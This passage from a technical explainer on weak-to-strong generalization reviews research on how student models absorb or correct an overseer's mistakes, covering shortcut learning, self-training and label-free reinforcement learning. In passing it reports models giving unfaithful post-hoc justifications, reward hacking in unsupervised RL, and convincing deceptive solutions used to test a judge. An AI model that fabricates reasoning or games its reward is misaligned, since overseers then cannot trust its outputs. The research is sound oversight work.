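Suppose soundness lies along a direction with λ = 1 and the late-marking habit along one with λ = 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of soundness and 5% of the habit. By t = 500, it has learned 99% of the habit too. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect without stopping early. It reduces the fraction learned along each direction to λ / (λ + β), where β is the penalty's strength. With β = 0.1, the student learns 91% of soundness and 9% of the habit.

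Medvedev and colleagues (2025) analysed early stopping in *random-feature networks*, which train only their final layer. Their student network is wider than its supervisor's. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) extends the analysis to an infinitely wide student. For some simple targets, stopping at the right time reduces the error to roughly the square of the supervisor's, so that an error of 0.01 becomes about 0.0001. A student with unlimited capacity therefore doesn't have to imitate its supervisor. However, the best stopping time depends on the target, and a target with several components may have no single stopping time that works for all of them. If the supervisor cannot represent part of the target, no stopping time reduces the error by more than a constant factor.

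In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), the student also learned its own features. With plenty of data, it made almost no errors on new cases while still disagreeing with many of the supervisor's labels. When training continued until the student matched every label, its error rate rose to nearly the supervisor's. As in the GPT-4 experiments, choosing when to stop training would require trusted labels.

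More weak labels can also help a student that copies them all. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a student that can represent its supervisor completely and fits every weak label, even though the supervisor does hardly better than chance. With too few weak labels, the student also performs at about chance. With enough of them, its error approaches zero. This is consistent with the LessWrong argument, because the student always has many more features than labels. If the labels greatly outnumbered the features, a least-squares fit would recover the supervisor's own rule.

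Early stopping and weight penalties protect the student only if the overseer's mistakes lie along directions with smaller λ than the truth does. If the preference for polished prose had λ = 1 and soundness had λ = 0.01, a student stopped at t = 5 would have learned 99% of the preference and 5% of soundness.

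## Which distinction wins when several fit the labels?

Suppose that half of 1,000 proofs are sound, and that half of the sound proofs and half of the unsound ones are polished. The mathematician marks everything correctly except the 250 polished unsound proofs, all of which pass. Soundness then agrees with 750 of the marks. Polish also agrees with 750 (the 500 polished proofs and the 250 clumsy unsound ones), although it has nothing to do with whether a proof is sound. If the student has to choose between these two distinctions, the marks give it no reason to prefer soundness. ("Sound or polished" fits all 1,000, so a student that can combine the two will copy the mathematician exactly.)

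A spurious feature that agrees with the overseer's mistakes can fit the labels as well as the intended one, and the student's representation may make it easier to learn. Polished and clumsy proofs, for example, may lie further apart than sound and unsound ones, so the variance λ along that direction is larger and the student learns it faster. Polish may also be simpler to compute, because a few sentences reveal it, while judging soundness means checking every step. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a prompt mentions that a famous professor favours option C. A language model may then choose C without working through the problem and make up a justification afterwards.

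### Availability and predictivity

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how often it indicates the correct training label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

They generated data from two hidden features. The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut feature's was equal or lower. Each feature set a point's position along its own direction in a 100-dimensional space. To make the shortcut more available, they scaled up its values, which spread the points further apart along its direction. In other runs, they passed the core feature through extra layers of a random network, which made recovering it take more computation.

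This stretching affected the trained networks, though it would not affect the best possible classifier. They relied more on the shortcut when the two features were equally predictive, and with enough stretching they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The bias was larger in deeper networks and small in networks without nonlinear steps between their layers.

For a wide two-layer network with a common nonlinearity called ReLU, Hermann and colleagues derived a condition for this. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut when:

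(stretching of shortcut) × μ(shortcut) > (stretching of core) × μ(core)

Here μ is the distance from the boundary to the centre of each class, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 0.9 gives μ = 1.28, and 0.7 gives μ = 0.52. A feature that is right 70% of the time would therefore overtake one that is right 90% of the time once its values were stretched about 2.4 times as much as the other's. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias, but not a useful estimate of its size.

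Image classifiers behaved similarly on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds. The models relied on the background more than its ability to predict the type of bird justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made them more accurate on birds in unusual surroundings.

### What later work found

According to this theory, linear networks have no such bias. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that they can, and that the earlier result depended on assuming very tight clusters. In their simplest case, the clusters' centres lie in perpendicular directions from the origin. After training with squared loss, the weight on a cluster's direction has the size:

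πm / (σ² + πm²)

π is the cluster's share of the data, m is its centre's distance from the origin, and σ² is the variance within clusters. Suppose m is 1, one cluster holds the 95% of cases in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and another holds the 5% in which it doesn't. If σ² is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83, so the small cluster counts for nearly as much as the large one. If σ² is 1, they are 0.49 and 0.05, and the large cluster dominates. Real data are usually spread out, so the second case seems more relevant.

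Lim and colleagues also found that the Waterbirds images group by background. This is a problem for a student that relies on the cluster assumption, because an image with a rare combination of bird and background would lie among images of the other kind of bird.

Lim and colleagues proved that strongly penalising large outputs only moves a linear network's boundary to where squared loss would put it, and that boundary still favours the shortcut. Some researchers had blamed this preference on cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as a network moves cases further from the boundary. Lim and colleagues also measured availability in a pretrained image classifier, and found that the shortcut labels it followed were more available than the true ones. However, they identified those labels from the classifier's predictions, so this does not show that availability could have identified the shortcut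 in advance.

Fine-tuning data can give language models similar habits. The model Tülu 3 tends to add "I hope it is correct" when it answers two-part mathematics questions. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces this to training examples that paired such questions with the phrase. Without those examples, the model never used the phrase, and changing the proportion of examples that contained it changed how often it appeared. How well a feature predicts the output therefore still matters, even when the feature is easy to pick up.

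Balancing the training data so that a shortcut no longer predicts the label can backfire, though it is the usual advice. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case of this with small transformers trained to classify the sum of five numbers as odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even.

| Share of training examples in which the shortcut gives the right answer | One layer, one attention head: runs that learned the true rule | Two layers, two attention heads: runs that learned the true rule |
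|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

Their explanation is that once a model fits the examples that follow the shortcut, those examples hardly affect training any more. The exceptions then dominate training, and a model with enough capacity can reorganise to fit them. They have not yet tested this explanation by intervening on the model. They count a run as successful if it reached perfect accuracy on the exceptions at any checkpoint. With a stronger weight penalty, 15 of 21 successful runs later lost that perfect accuracy.

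This mechanism depends on correct labels for the exceptions. If the mathematician had marked the 250 polished but unsound proofs correctly, they would be exceptions to the rule "polished means sound". The mathematician marked them as sound, so they fit the rule instead. More capacity is therefore less likely to help the student abandon a shortcut that the overseer also follows.

### A professor's opinion, punctuation and tense

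These experiments trained models on labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked which distinction wins when a method has no labels for the task. They used Llama 3.1 8B with only pretraining. Some methods prompted the model and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". Others used probes, including the label-free methods CCS and PCA. The researchers trained another probe, called easy-to-hard, on correct labels for a much simpler task, comparing two numbers, hoping that the direction it found would also work on harder questions.

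In the first test, the model saw one correct and one incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem and had to say which was better. The researchers attached a cue to one of the two solutions at random, so the cue carried no information about which was correct:

| Cue | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| The prompt says that a professor gave this solution's answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
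| The solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| The solution is in the past or future tense | Mostly stayed within 2 points |

A method that always followed the professor would be right half of the time. If a method normally scored 85%, a fall to 75% would mean that it followed the professor on about 29% of the problems and worked as usual on the rest. The cue therefore only partly replaced correctness as the distinction the method followed, whereas the random words completely misled some of Farquhar and colleagues' probes.

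Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient cue. They did not measure salience separately, so they can rank the cues by salience only from the same drops in accuracy that salience is meant to explain. The suggestion is plausible, since a professor's opinion is usually good evidence about the answer and the tense of a solution is not.

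The other two datasets contain competing features that occur naturally. LIAR is a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website, each with one label for accuracy and another for political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated in the version tested. With a prompt about political leaning, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, this was still true of every method except ensembles of PCA probes.

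In Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from news sites, the competing features were whether a comment was toxic and whether it was sexually explicit. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, all but one method gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. The exception was a prompting method that repeatedly reuses the model's own answers as examples.

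Salience may not fully explain the LIAR result. A statement's political leaning is often clear from its wording, while checking its accuracy takes facts that a model with eight billion parameters may lack. Either way, asking for the right concept in words did not reliably produce it, which weakens the case for replacing the mathematician's marks with the question "is this proof sound?"

#### Ensembles and easy labels

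Canavan and colleagues had hoped two changes would help. The first was to combine many probes, in case at least one tracked the truth. They used up to 256 random directions or principal components, weighted either by agreement with the rest of the ensemble or by accuracy on the number comparisons. The second was to train a single probe on both the CCS loss for the unlabelled hard questions and ordinary supervised loss for the labelled easy ones.

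Both sometimes did better than the existing methods, but not reliably. PCA ensembles avoided political leaning on LIAR but not the more salient feature on Civil Comments. Cluster normalization, which had helped against random words in earlier work, made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA when the prompt quoted a professor.

The choice of easy task may be part of the reason. Statements such as "fifty is larger than thirty" don't mention professors or politics, so a probe that responds to a mixture of truth and the professor's opinion can still classify all of them correctly. The easy labels therefore don't remove the probe's response to the professor's opinion. Labels on easy mathematics problems in which a professor was sometimes wrong would test this approach better.

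Easy labels did help on another task, distinguishing malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe. With Llama 3.1 70B, the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and no other method exceeded 0.75. With the 8B model, the probe reached only 0.67. The other methods did poorly on this task even with balanced data, which Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute partly to conspicuous but irrelevant features such as answer length. They also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. CCS learned to separate the two subjects, and the method that reused its own answers ended up labelling every liberal opinion as correct.

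Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not test supervised fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method. Even unreliable labels could steer a student model away from the professor's opinion if the overseer's mistakes were unrelated to that opinion. But if the overseer also tended to trust professors, its labels would probably make the problem worse.

### When the supervisor and student learn from different mixtures

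*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) directly studies training on weak labels. In the paper's theory, every input has a core feature, which determines the label, and a group feature, which determines whether the input belongs to the majority or a minority. In its example of a photograph, the core feature is the cow or camel, and the group feature is whether the background is typical for that animal.

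The supervisor's representation contains the core feature and also many combinations of core and group features, so it may represent the same animal differently on different backgrounds. The student's representation contains at most as many of these combinations, and usually fewer. Both models could represent the correct answer exactly, so the supervisor makes mistakes only because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels.

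Let the minority make up a share ηₗ of the supervisor's labelled data, ηᵤ of the data that the supervisor labels for the student, and ηₜ of the test cases. If the two models' group features have nothing in common and there are unlimited weak labels, their errors are proportional to:

supervisor: p + D(ηₜ − ηₗ)²

student: 1 + D(ηᵤ − ηₗ)²

The number p is at least 2 and measures how elaborate the supervisor's group representation is. D measures how far apart it places the two groups, relative to the spread within each. Liu and colleagues discuss a supervisor whose labelled data are 40% minority cases, with a balanced test. With p = 2 and D = 20, the formulas give:

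| Minority share in the student's data | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 1.45 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |

With a 10% minority share, the student does worse than its supervisor whenever D is greater than 12.5 × (p − 1), however many weak labels it gets.

The squared difference arises because a fitted regression line is most reliable near the average of its data. Noise may lead the supervisor to overrate a cue on typical backgrounds and underrate it on unusual ones, but these errors tend to offset each other at the mixture of backgrounds in the supervisor's training data. The student cannot separate the supervisor's errors by group, so it learns their average over its own data. The errors largely cancel if the student's data has the same mixture as the supervisor's; otherwise, an error proportional to ηᵤ − ηₗ remains, and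 squared loss squares it. More weak labels help the student learn this average more precisely, but the average still includes the error, which only more or cleaner labels for the supervisor would reduce.

If the two models share group features, the student generally gains less, and the best mixture for its data may differ from the supervisor's. But with equal mixtures and enough weak labels, the student never does worse than its supervisor in this theory.

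The theory covers a milder problem than the mathematician's tendency to accept broken proofs when they are polished. In the theory, the group feature does not predict the label, and the supervisor would learn the correct answer with unlimited data. The result would apply to a mathematician who had practised mostly on textbook proofs and then marked mostly machine-written ones, but it does not cover one who would accept polished, broken proofs after any amount of practice.

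#### Results on images

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets with pairs drawn from five pretrained models, keeping the representations fixed and training only the final classifier. First they gave the supervisor balanced data and increased the minority share in the student's data. This brought the two mixtures closer together, so the theory predicts that the student's gain over its supervisor should rise. Then they gave the supervisor data with the dataset's original, very small minority share and made the student's data more balanced. This moved the mixtures apart, so the gain should fall.

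| Dataset | Label and spurious feature | Original minority share | Pairs whose gain rose (balanced supervisor) | Pairs whose gain fell (imbalanced supervisor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird; background | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | Age; gender | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog; indoor or outdoor scene | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Kind of object; background | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

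Most pairs behaved as predicted. More surprisingly, the last column shows that balancing the student's data usually made the student less accurate, since the supervisor stayed the same and a smaller gain therefore means a worse student. A developer who balanced the unlabelled data to remove a spurious correlation could thus reduce the student's accuracy if the overseer's experience was unbalanced.

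### Retraining on the cases the student is sure about

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that does not require knowing which group a case belongs to. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they select the fraction of cases on which the student is most confident and retrain it on the weak labels for those cases, with this loss:

loss = (1 − P^q) / q

Here p is the probability the student gives the weak label, and q is a number between 0 and 1. When q is close to 0, the loss is nearly the same as ordinary cross-entropy. When p is 1%, the penalty is about 4.6 under cross-entropy but about 1.4 with q = 0.7. A higher q therefore puts less pressure on the student to adopt labels it confidently rejects.

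The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons across model pairs, datasets and the two kinds of mismatch. The mean improvement, relative to the student's accuracy without retraining, was 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. Accuracy on the worst-served group improved by 21.1% on Waterbirds, 3.8% on BFFHQ and 7.7% on BG-COCO; ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined groups. On Waterbirds, the remedy also helped more than the confidence term that Burns and colleagues used with GPT-4.

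These figures may somewhat overstate performance. Liu and colleagues tried several values of q and several fractions of the data, and when they needed a validation set, they drew it from the balanced test data. An overseer would not have such a set of correct labels.

When the supervisor had learned from imbalanced data and the student's data were balanced, selecting confident cases mattered more than the new loss. Using all the cases lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while going back to cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0. Judging by the paper's plots, selection helped because it removed many wrong labels and brought the student's mixture of groups closer to the supervisor's. The confident cases came almost entirely from the majority group, and both the supervisor and the student nearly always labelled them correctly.

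The remedy should fail when the student is confident about the spurious distinction. Suppose the student has learned to recognise polish and is most confident about the 500 polished proofs. If the developers retrain it on the 400 proofs it is most confident about, all 400 are labelled "sound", and about half of those labels are wrong. Selection would thus raise the share of wrong labels from a quarter, in the full set of 1,000, to about half. The gentler loss would not help, because the student already agrees with the labels.

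Liu and colleagues run no experiment that isolates a student confident in a spurious feature. In the datasets they plot, more confident predictions were more often correct, as the remedy requires. The remedy lowered accuracy in three comparisons, and in all three the supervisor had learned from imbalanced data and one of the two models was MAE, an image model. Liu and colleagues mention that Nam and colleagues (2020) found that the same loss amplified bias on correctly labelled data with spurious correlations. They answer that they apply the loss only to weak labels on a high-confidence subset, which is reassuring only if the student's confidence comes from the intended feature.

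## Does training on a model's own labels correct mistakes or fix them in place?

Retraining a student on the cases it is most confident about is one round of *self-training*. Developers usually repeat the process:

1. The student predicts a label for every case.
2. The developers keep the confident predictions, or push all the probabilities closer to 0 or 1.
3. They train the student on these labels and return to the first step.

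The overseer supplies no new labels along the way, so any correction has to come from how the student groups the cases.

### Why rewarding confidence moves the boundary

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If the student gives a proof a probability p of being sound, its entropy is:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.33 when p is 0.9 and 0.06 when p is 0.99. Cases close to the student's boundary have probabilities near 0.5, so average entropy is high when the boundary runs through a dense region. Training that minimises entropy therefore pushes the boundary into a sparse region. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces the recent practice of rewarding language models for confidence back to low-density separation.

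However, the boundary can settle in any sparse region. In the earlier example of three groups on a line, a boundary in either gap has low entropy, so where it ends up depends largely on where it starts.

The confidence term that Burns and colleagues used with GPT-4 also trains the student toward its own answers, but the overseer's weak labels counteract this. Once α, the weight on the student's own answer, passes 0.5, an overseer's label can reverse the student's verdict only indirectly, through its effect on similar proofs. The overseer's labels have most of their influence early in training, while α is small.

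### Two clusters over three rounds

Suppose two clusters each contain many proofs with the same true label. The mathematician marked 60% of the first cluster correctly and 40% of the second. In each round, the student relabels every proof with the majority label of nine proofs drawn at random from its cluster:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels in the first cluster | 60% | 73% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
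| Correct labels in the second cluster | 40% | 27% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| Share of either cluster that has its majority label | 60% | 73% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

The loop corrects the labels in the first cluster and makes every label in the second wrong. If the clusters are the same size, half of all labels are correct in every round, and only the student's certainty changes. Stopping after one round would keep some correct labels in the second cluster but leave 27% of the labels in the first wrong.

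### A guarantee and its conditions

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* proves that retraining must reduce the error under four conditions:

- The current labels are wrong for less than a third of the cases in every class.
- Within a class, any set of cases no larger than the share of mistakes has a neighbourhood more than three times its own size.
- Only a small share of cases, μ, lie right next to a case from another class.
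- Training rewards the student both for fitting the current labels and for giving neighbouring cases the same answer.

Let c be the expansion factor in the second condition, or 1 divided by the highest error rate in any class if that is smaller. Then:

new error ≤ [2 / (c − 1)] × old error + [2c / (c − 1)] × μ

The first term comes from a counting argument. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proofs have wrong labels, spread evenly over the classes, with c = 9 and μ = 0. Suppose also that a new student treats all neighbours alike and repeats 20 of the 100 mistakes. Those 20 proofs have a neighbourhood of at least 180 proofs with the same true label, counting themselves. At most 100 of the 180 have wrong labels, so at least 80 have correct ones, and the student gets those 80 wrong too. It disagrees with the labels on these 80 and on the 80 mistakes it corrected, 160 in total. A student with no errors would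 disagree on only 100, so training would select that student instead. By the same count, the student can repeat at most 100 / 8 = 12.5 mistakes. It can add at most as many new ones, so its error is at most 2.5%.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the labels get worse. If 30% of the labels in every class are wrong, c can be at most 3.33, and the bound is about 26% even with perfect separation between classes. Concentrated errors can also break the second condition. A separate cluster with only wrong labels has no neighbours outside itself, so its expansion factor is 1, however few cases it contains.

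However, the theorem doesn't require gaps that show up in the distances between examples. For bell-shaped classes in many dimensions, c can be 6 when up to 16% of the labels are wrong, which cuts the error to 40% of its former level, apart from the term in μ. This holds even if two points from the same class are typically much further apart than the centres of the two classes.

### When self-training drops a spurious feature

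A student may already rely partly on polish when self-training begins. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem for linear classifiers. In its setting, the spurious feature correlates with the label in the labelled data but is unrelated to it in the unlabelled data, where it only adds noise to the classifier's score. The self-training step there minimises e^(−|score|), which behaves much like entropy.

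Suppose genuine evidence of soundness contributes 2 to a proof's score, and polish, a spurious feature, adds or subtracts 1. The average loss is (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) / 2 = 0.21 with polish and e⁻² = 0.14 without it, so training on proofs with such clear evidence pushes the weight on polish toward zero. If the genuine evidence contributes 0, the loss is e⁻¹ = 0.37 with polish and 1 without it, so training on these proofs increases the weight.

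Very clear cases hardly count, because their loss is already close to zero. A student could be right and extremely confident about most proofs and still come to rely more on polish, if it had no genuine evidence about the rest. Chen and colleagues prove that the weight on the spurious feature shrinks to zero if the starting classifier is accurate enough, does not rely on the feature too heavily, and the cases range smoothly from unclear to clear. (*Self-Training* (2022), a survey, describes another convergence result for linear models that also depends on the starting point.)

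Experiments with neural networks showed how much the start matters:

| Task | Spurious feature in the labelled data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits | Colour, with a 95% correlation setting | 82% | 91% |
| Recognising digits | Colour, with a 97% correlation setting | 72% | 67% |
| Telling gender from photographs | Hair colour, always matching | 81% | 88% |

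On the photographs, most of the predictions that self-training corrected had been wrong because of hair colour. In the digit task, a slightly stronger correlation produced a worse starting classifier, which self-training made even worse.

The result is encouraging for the mathematician's student only if polish and soundness are unrelated in the unmarked proofs. A developer could try to arrange this by collecting proofs from many kinds of authors. But a student that starts out judging mainly by polish would probably come to rely on it even more.

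### Letting the student rewrite the labels

Developers can put some weakly labelled examples in the student's prompt, collect its own answers to other questions, and fine-tune it on those answers instead of directly on the weak labels. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) uses this method and calls it *refinement*.

One of their tasks was to teach a model to talk like a pirate. The weak model Falcon-7B answered in the right style but named the wrong actor for a film role. GPT-3.5, with other pirate answers in its prompt, kept the style and named the right actor. The table gives scores out of 10 from GPT-4o for a GPT-4o-mini student whose weak labels came from Llama 2 7B:

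| Training method | Accuracy of content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Passing labels through an intermediate model | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Weak labels mixed with the student's own answers | 7.9 | 2.4 |

The last row stands in for the confidence term, which the researchers could not add to OpenAI's training. The student hardly learned the style there, which shows the risk of trusting it too much. On mathematics problems, refinement made GPT-3.5 better than it was before any training, while plain training on weak labels often made it worse. GPT-4o-mini gained little. Comparing the student with its untrained self is a stricter test than PGR, which compares it with its supervisor.

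The supporting theorem treats the student as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas. The error from choosing the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of weak examples in the prompt. But the theorem assumes that the weak model's mistakes are not evidence for any other concept the student has. The mathematician's mistakes violate this assumption because they are evidence for "what this mathematician would accept", so the theorem does not cover the main worry about overseers.

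Refinement has limits even for less troublesome errors. In a follow-up, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove that in a more general version of this model, both refinement and plain weak training leave an error that more data cannot remove. With a limited number of examples in the prompt, the student still gives some weight to the wrong concepts, which affects its new labels.

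An idealised alternative avoids the error in theory. It identifies the concepts in the student's outputs and in the weak data separately, matches them, and then uses the student's version. To test this, the researchers clustered outputs from a model with two personas, picked the cluster closest to the weak data, and fine-tuned the student on it. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas refinement did not fully transfer it. This result fits the pointing view, since the weak labels were needed only to identify a cluster. However, the researchers had built the two personas into the test, and the proof requires each weak concept to resemble its counterpart in the student more than any other concept.

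#### Choosing which labels to rewrite

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the student's labels only where the student probably knows the answer. A classifier estimates this probability. Above 0.8, the student's own label replaces the weak one. Below it, the method smooths the weak label using nearby cases in the student's representation:

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the labels in the batch

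Cases with more similar representations get more weight in the average. The smoothing can't lower a firm "sound" (1) below 0.9, and it can reverse a label only if the label's confidence is under about 56%. It could therefore make the mathematician's yes-or-no marks less certain, but it could never reverse one.

With a Qwen supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion, the PGR was:

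| Method | Science questions | Yes-or-no reading questions | Common-sense reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on weak labels | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| With the confidence term | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Selective labels without smoothing | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Selective labels with smoothing | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Most of the gain came from choosing between the labels. The classifier that made this choice was trained on correct labels from other datasets to predict when the student was right. It transferred reasonably well between subjects, but such a classifier might not detect mistakes the student shares with the overseer.

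### Rewards from the model's own majority answer

Since 2025, much of the evidence on self-training has come from reinforcement learning without being given the correct answers. In a common version, the model answers each problem several times, and training rewards the answers that match the majority. Other versions reward the model's confidence directly.

He et al. found that accuracy rose at first and then fell with every such method they tested. They theorize that these rewards only sharpen the model's initial distribution of answers, which raises accuracy if the model is more confident in its correct answers and lowers it otherwise. The model's initial state predicted when accuracy would collapse better than engineering choices did. They also used the number of training steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers.

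*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. All of its methods eventually collapsed, but the best one, when stopped early, outperformed training on correct answers for two Qwen3 models. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model at reasoning, collapsed immediately under every method. The experiments used a validation set to detect collapse, and an overseer would not have one.

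Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives the push on a single problem. With two possible answers and three attempts per problem, the average push towards the correct answer is proportional to:

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here p is the model's current probability of giving the correct answer. The push is +0.048 when p is 0.6 and −0.048 when p is 0.4, and it shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Training therefore moves the model towards its current majority answer on each problem and then leaves it there, as in the two clusters.

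This does not explain why a model sometimes ends up giving *the same* answer to every problem, or why that happens mainly with large training sets. He and colleagues found training stable with up to 128 problems, while runs with 512 or more consistently ended in reward hacking. Ding's explanation is that problems share parameters, such as a general preference for one answer. Each problem's own parameters receive only a small part of the training signal, but a shared preference collects it from all the problems at once. With more problems, individual answers take longer to settle, and the shared preference has more time to take over. Collapse begins at roughly this number of problems:

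N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (s²G)

The coupling s measures how strongly the shared preference affects each problem, and δ is the size of the random push that starts it. G falls as the model's initial confidence rises. If s is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, a model that gives its preferred answers a probability of 60% collapses at about 660 problems, and one that gives them 70% collapses at about 3,400. Above about 79%, this simple model never collapses, whether the preferred answers are right or wrong.

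In a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. But the theory's forecasts for individual runs were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. A bonus for varied answers stopped the model from favouring one answer, but the collapse moved to another shared direction and accuracy still fell.

A bonus for exploration may also come too late. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 64 multiple-choice questions. At some settings, the bonus kept a model with varied answers from collapsing but did not restore variety in one that had already collapsed. Developers who notice a collapse may therefore need to go back to an earlier version of the model.

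He and colleagues saw steadier improvement when the model checked its own answers, in tasks where checking is easier than solving. That is less useful to the mathematician, for whom checking is hard.

### Coherence as the favourable case

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why training on a model's own answers can work at all. They define the *coherence* of a full set of answers as its log-probability under the pretrained model, adding one answer at a time:

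coherence = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set of individually most likely answers. For example, suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. Mustard and ketchup are each more popular, at 35%, but only 17.5% of people combine them. Internal coherence maximization, the label-free method described earlier, optimises a close variant of this coherence score.

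Coherence with its sign reversed is the number of bits, B, needed to describe the answers using the pretrained model. Fewer bits leave less room to fit the labels by accident. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy on all cases differs from the accuracy on N randomly chosen labelled cases by at most:

√[(2B + 1.44 + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the limit is 15 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 20 bits to describe and 32 points for one that takes 100. A pretrained model is a good basis for this measure if it predicts the true answers well, because those answers then have a short description. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best available predictor also maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They say this does not make coherence the best method in practice. Their claim that coherence can replace labels altogether is a conjecture.

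The bound also assumes that the labels are correct. If the mathematician supplies them, "accuracy" means agreement with the mathematician, and a coherent student that fits those labels will keep agreeing with the mathematician on new proofs.

In the main experiment, a Llama model with one billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems, using its other answers as examples. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in each run's best round, typically around round 20, averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers. Half of the samples also had to come from the original prompt, because the model otherwise sometimes converged on a narrow set of answers.

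A second experiment is closer to the mathematician's problem. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones for groups of related problems. A very small judge model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read each solution separately. But the honest solutions made each other more predictable, and a score based on this separated the two kinds better. Qiu and colleagues argue that being plausible across enough related contexts amounts to being truthful. That seems too strong, since a consistent false theory can also be plausible across all those contexts. They reply that pretraining makes most such theories improbable, but leave open whether it always singles out the truth.

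### Signs of entrenchment

Developers can detect some failures without correct labels. A student that gives the same answer to unrelated problems has collapsed, and so has one that labels nearly every proof sound when the developers know that many are not. Qiu and colleagues sometimes saw the text become unnatural after many rounds. Developers can also train several students from different starting points. If the students become confident but contradict each other, some must have settled on wrong labels.

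Agreement between students is much weaker evidence, because students that learn from the same marks can all learn the same mistake. Rising confidence and a rising majority reward are no better, since both occur whether the student corrects mistakes or fixes them in place. Even a record of every label the student changed would not distinguish the two clusters in the earlier table, because the student overturns 40% of the marks in each. Those marks were the mathematician's mistakes in the first cluster and the mathematician's only correct marks in the second.

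## How many trusted labels does it take to choose the right grouping?

One trusted label from each of those two clusters would have shown which one the student had corrected and which it had got wrong. More unmarked proofs, or more marks from the same mathematician, could not have shown this, however many there were. The number of trusted labels a developer needs depends mainly on how often the rival groupings disagree and whether anyone can judge those cases.

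### Two worlds with the same data

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies a developer who has several overseers and must decide how much to rely on each. It constructs two worlds that have the same inputs, weak labels and student, but in which the developer should make opposite decisions.

Suppose each proof has three properties, u, z and v. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The student's representation contains u and z but not v. Two overseers score the proofs like this:

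overseer 1: 2u + z + v

overseer 2: −2u + z − v

The true score is ½u + v in world A and −½u − v in world B. The student can't express v, so in both worlds it learns 2u + z from overseer 1 and −2u + z from overseer 2.

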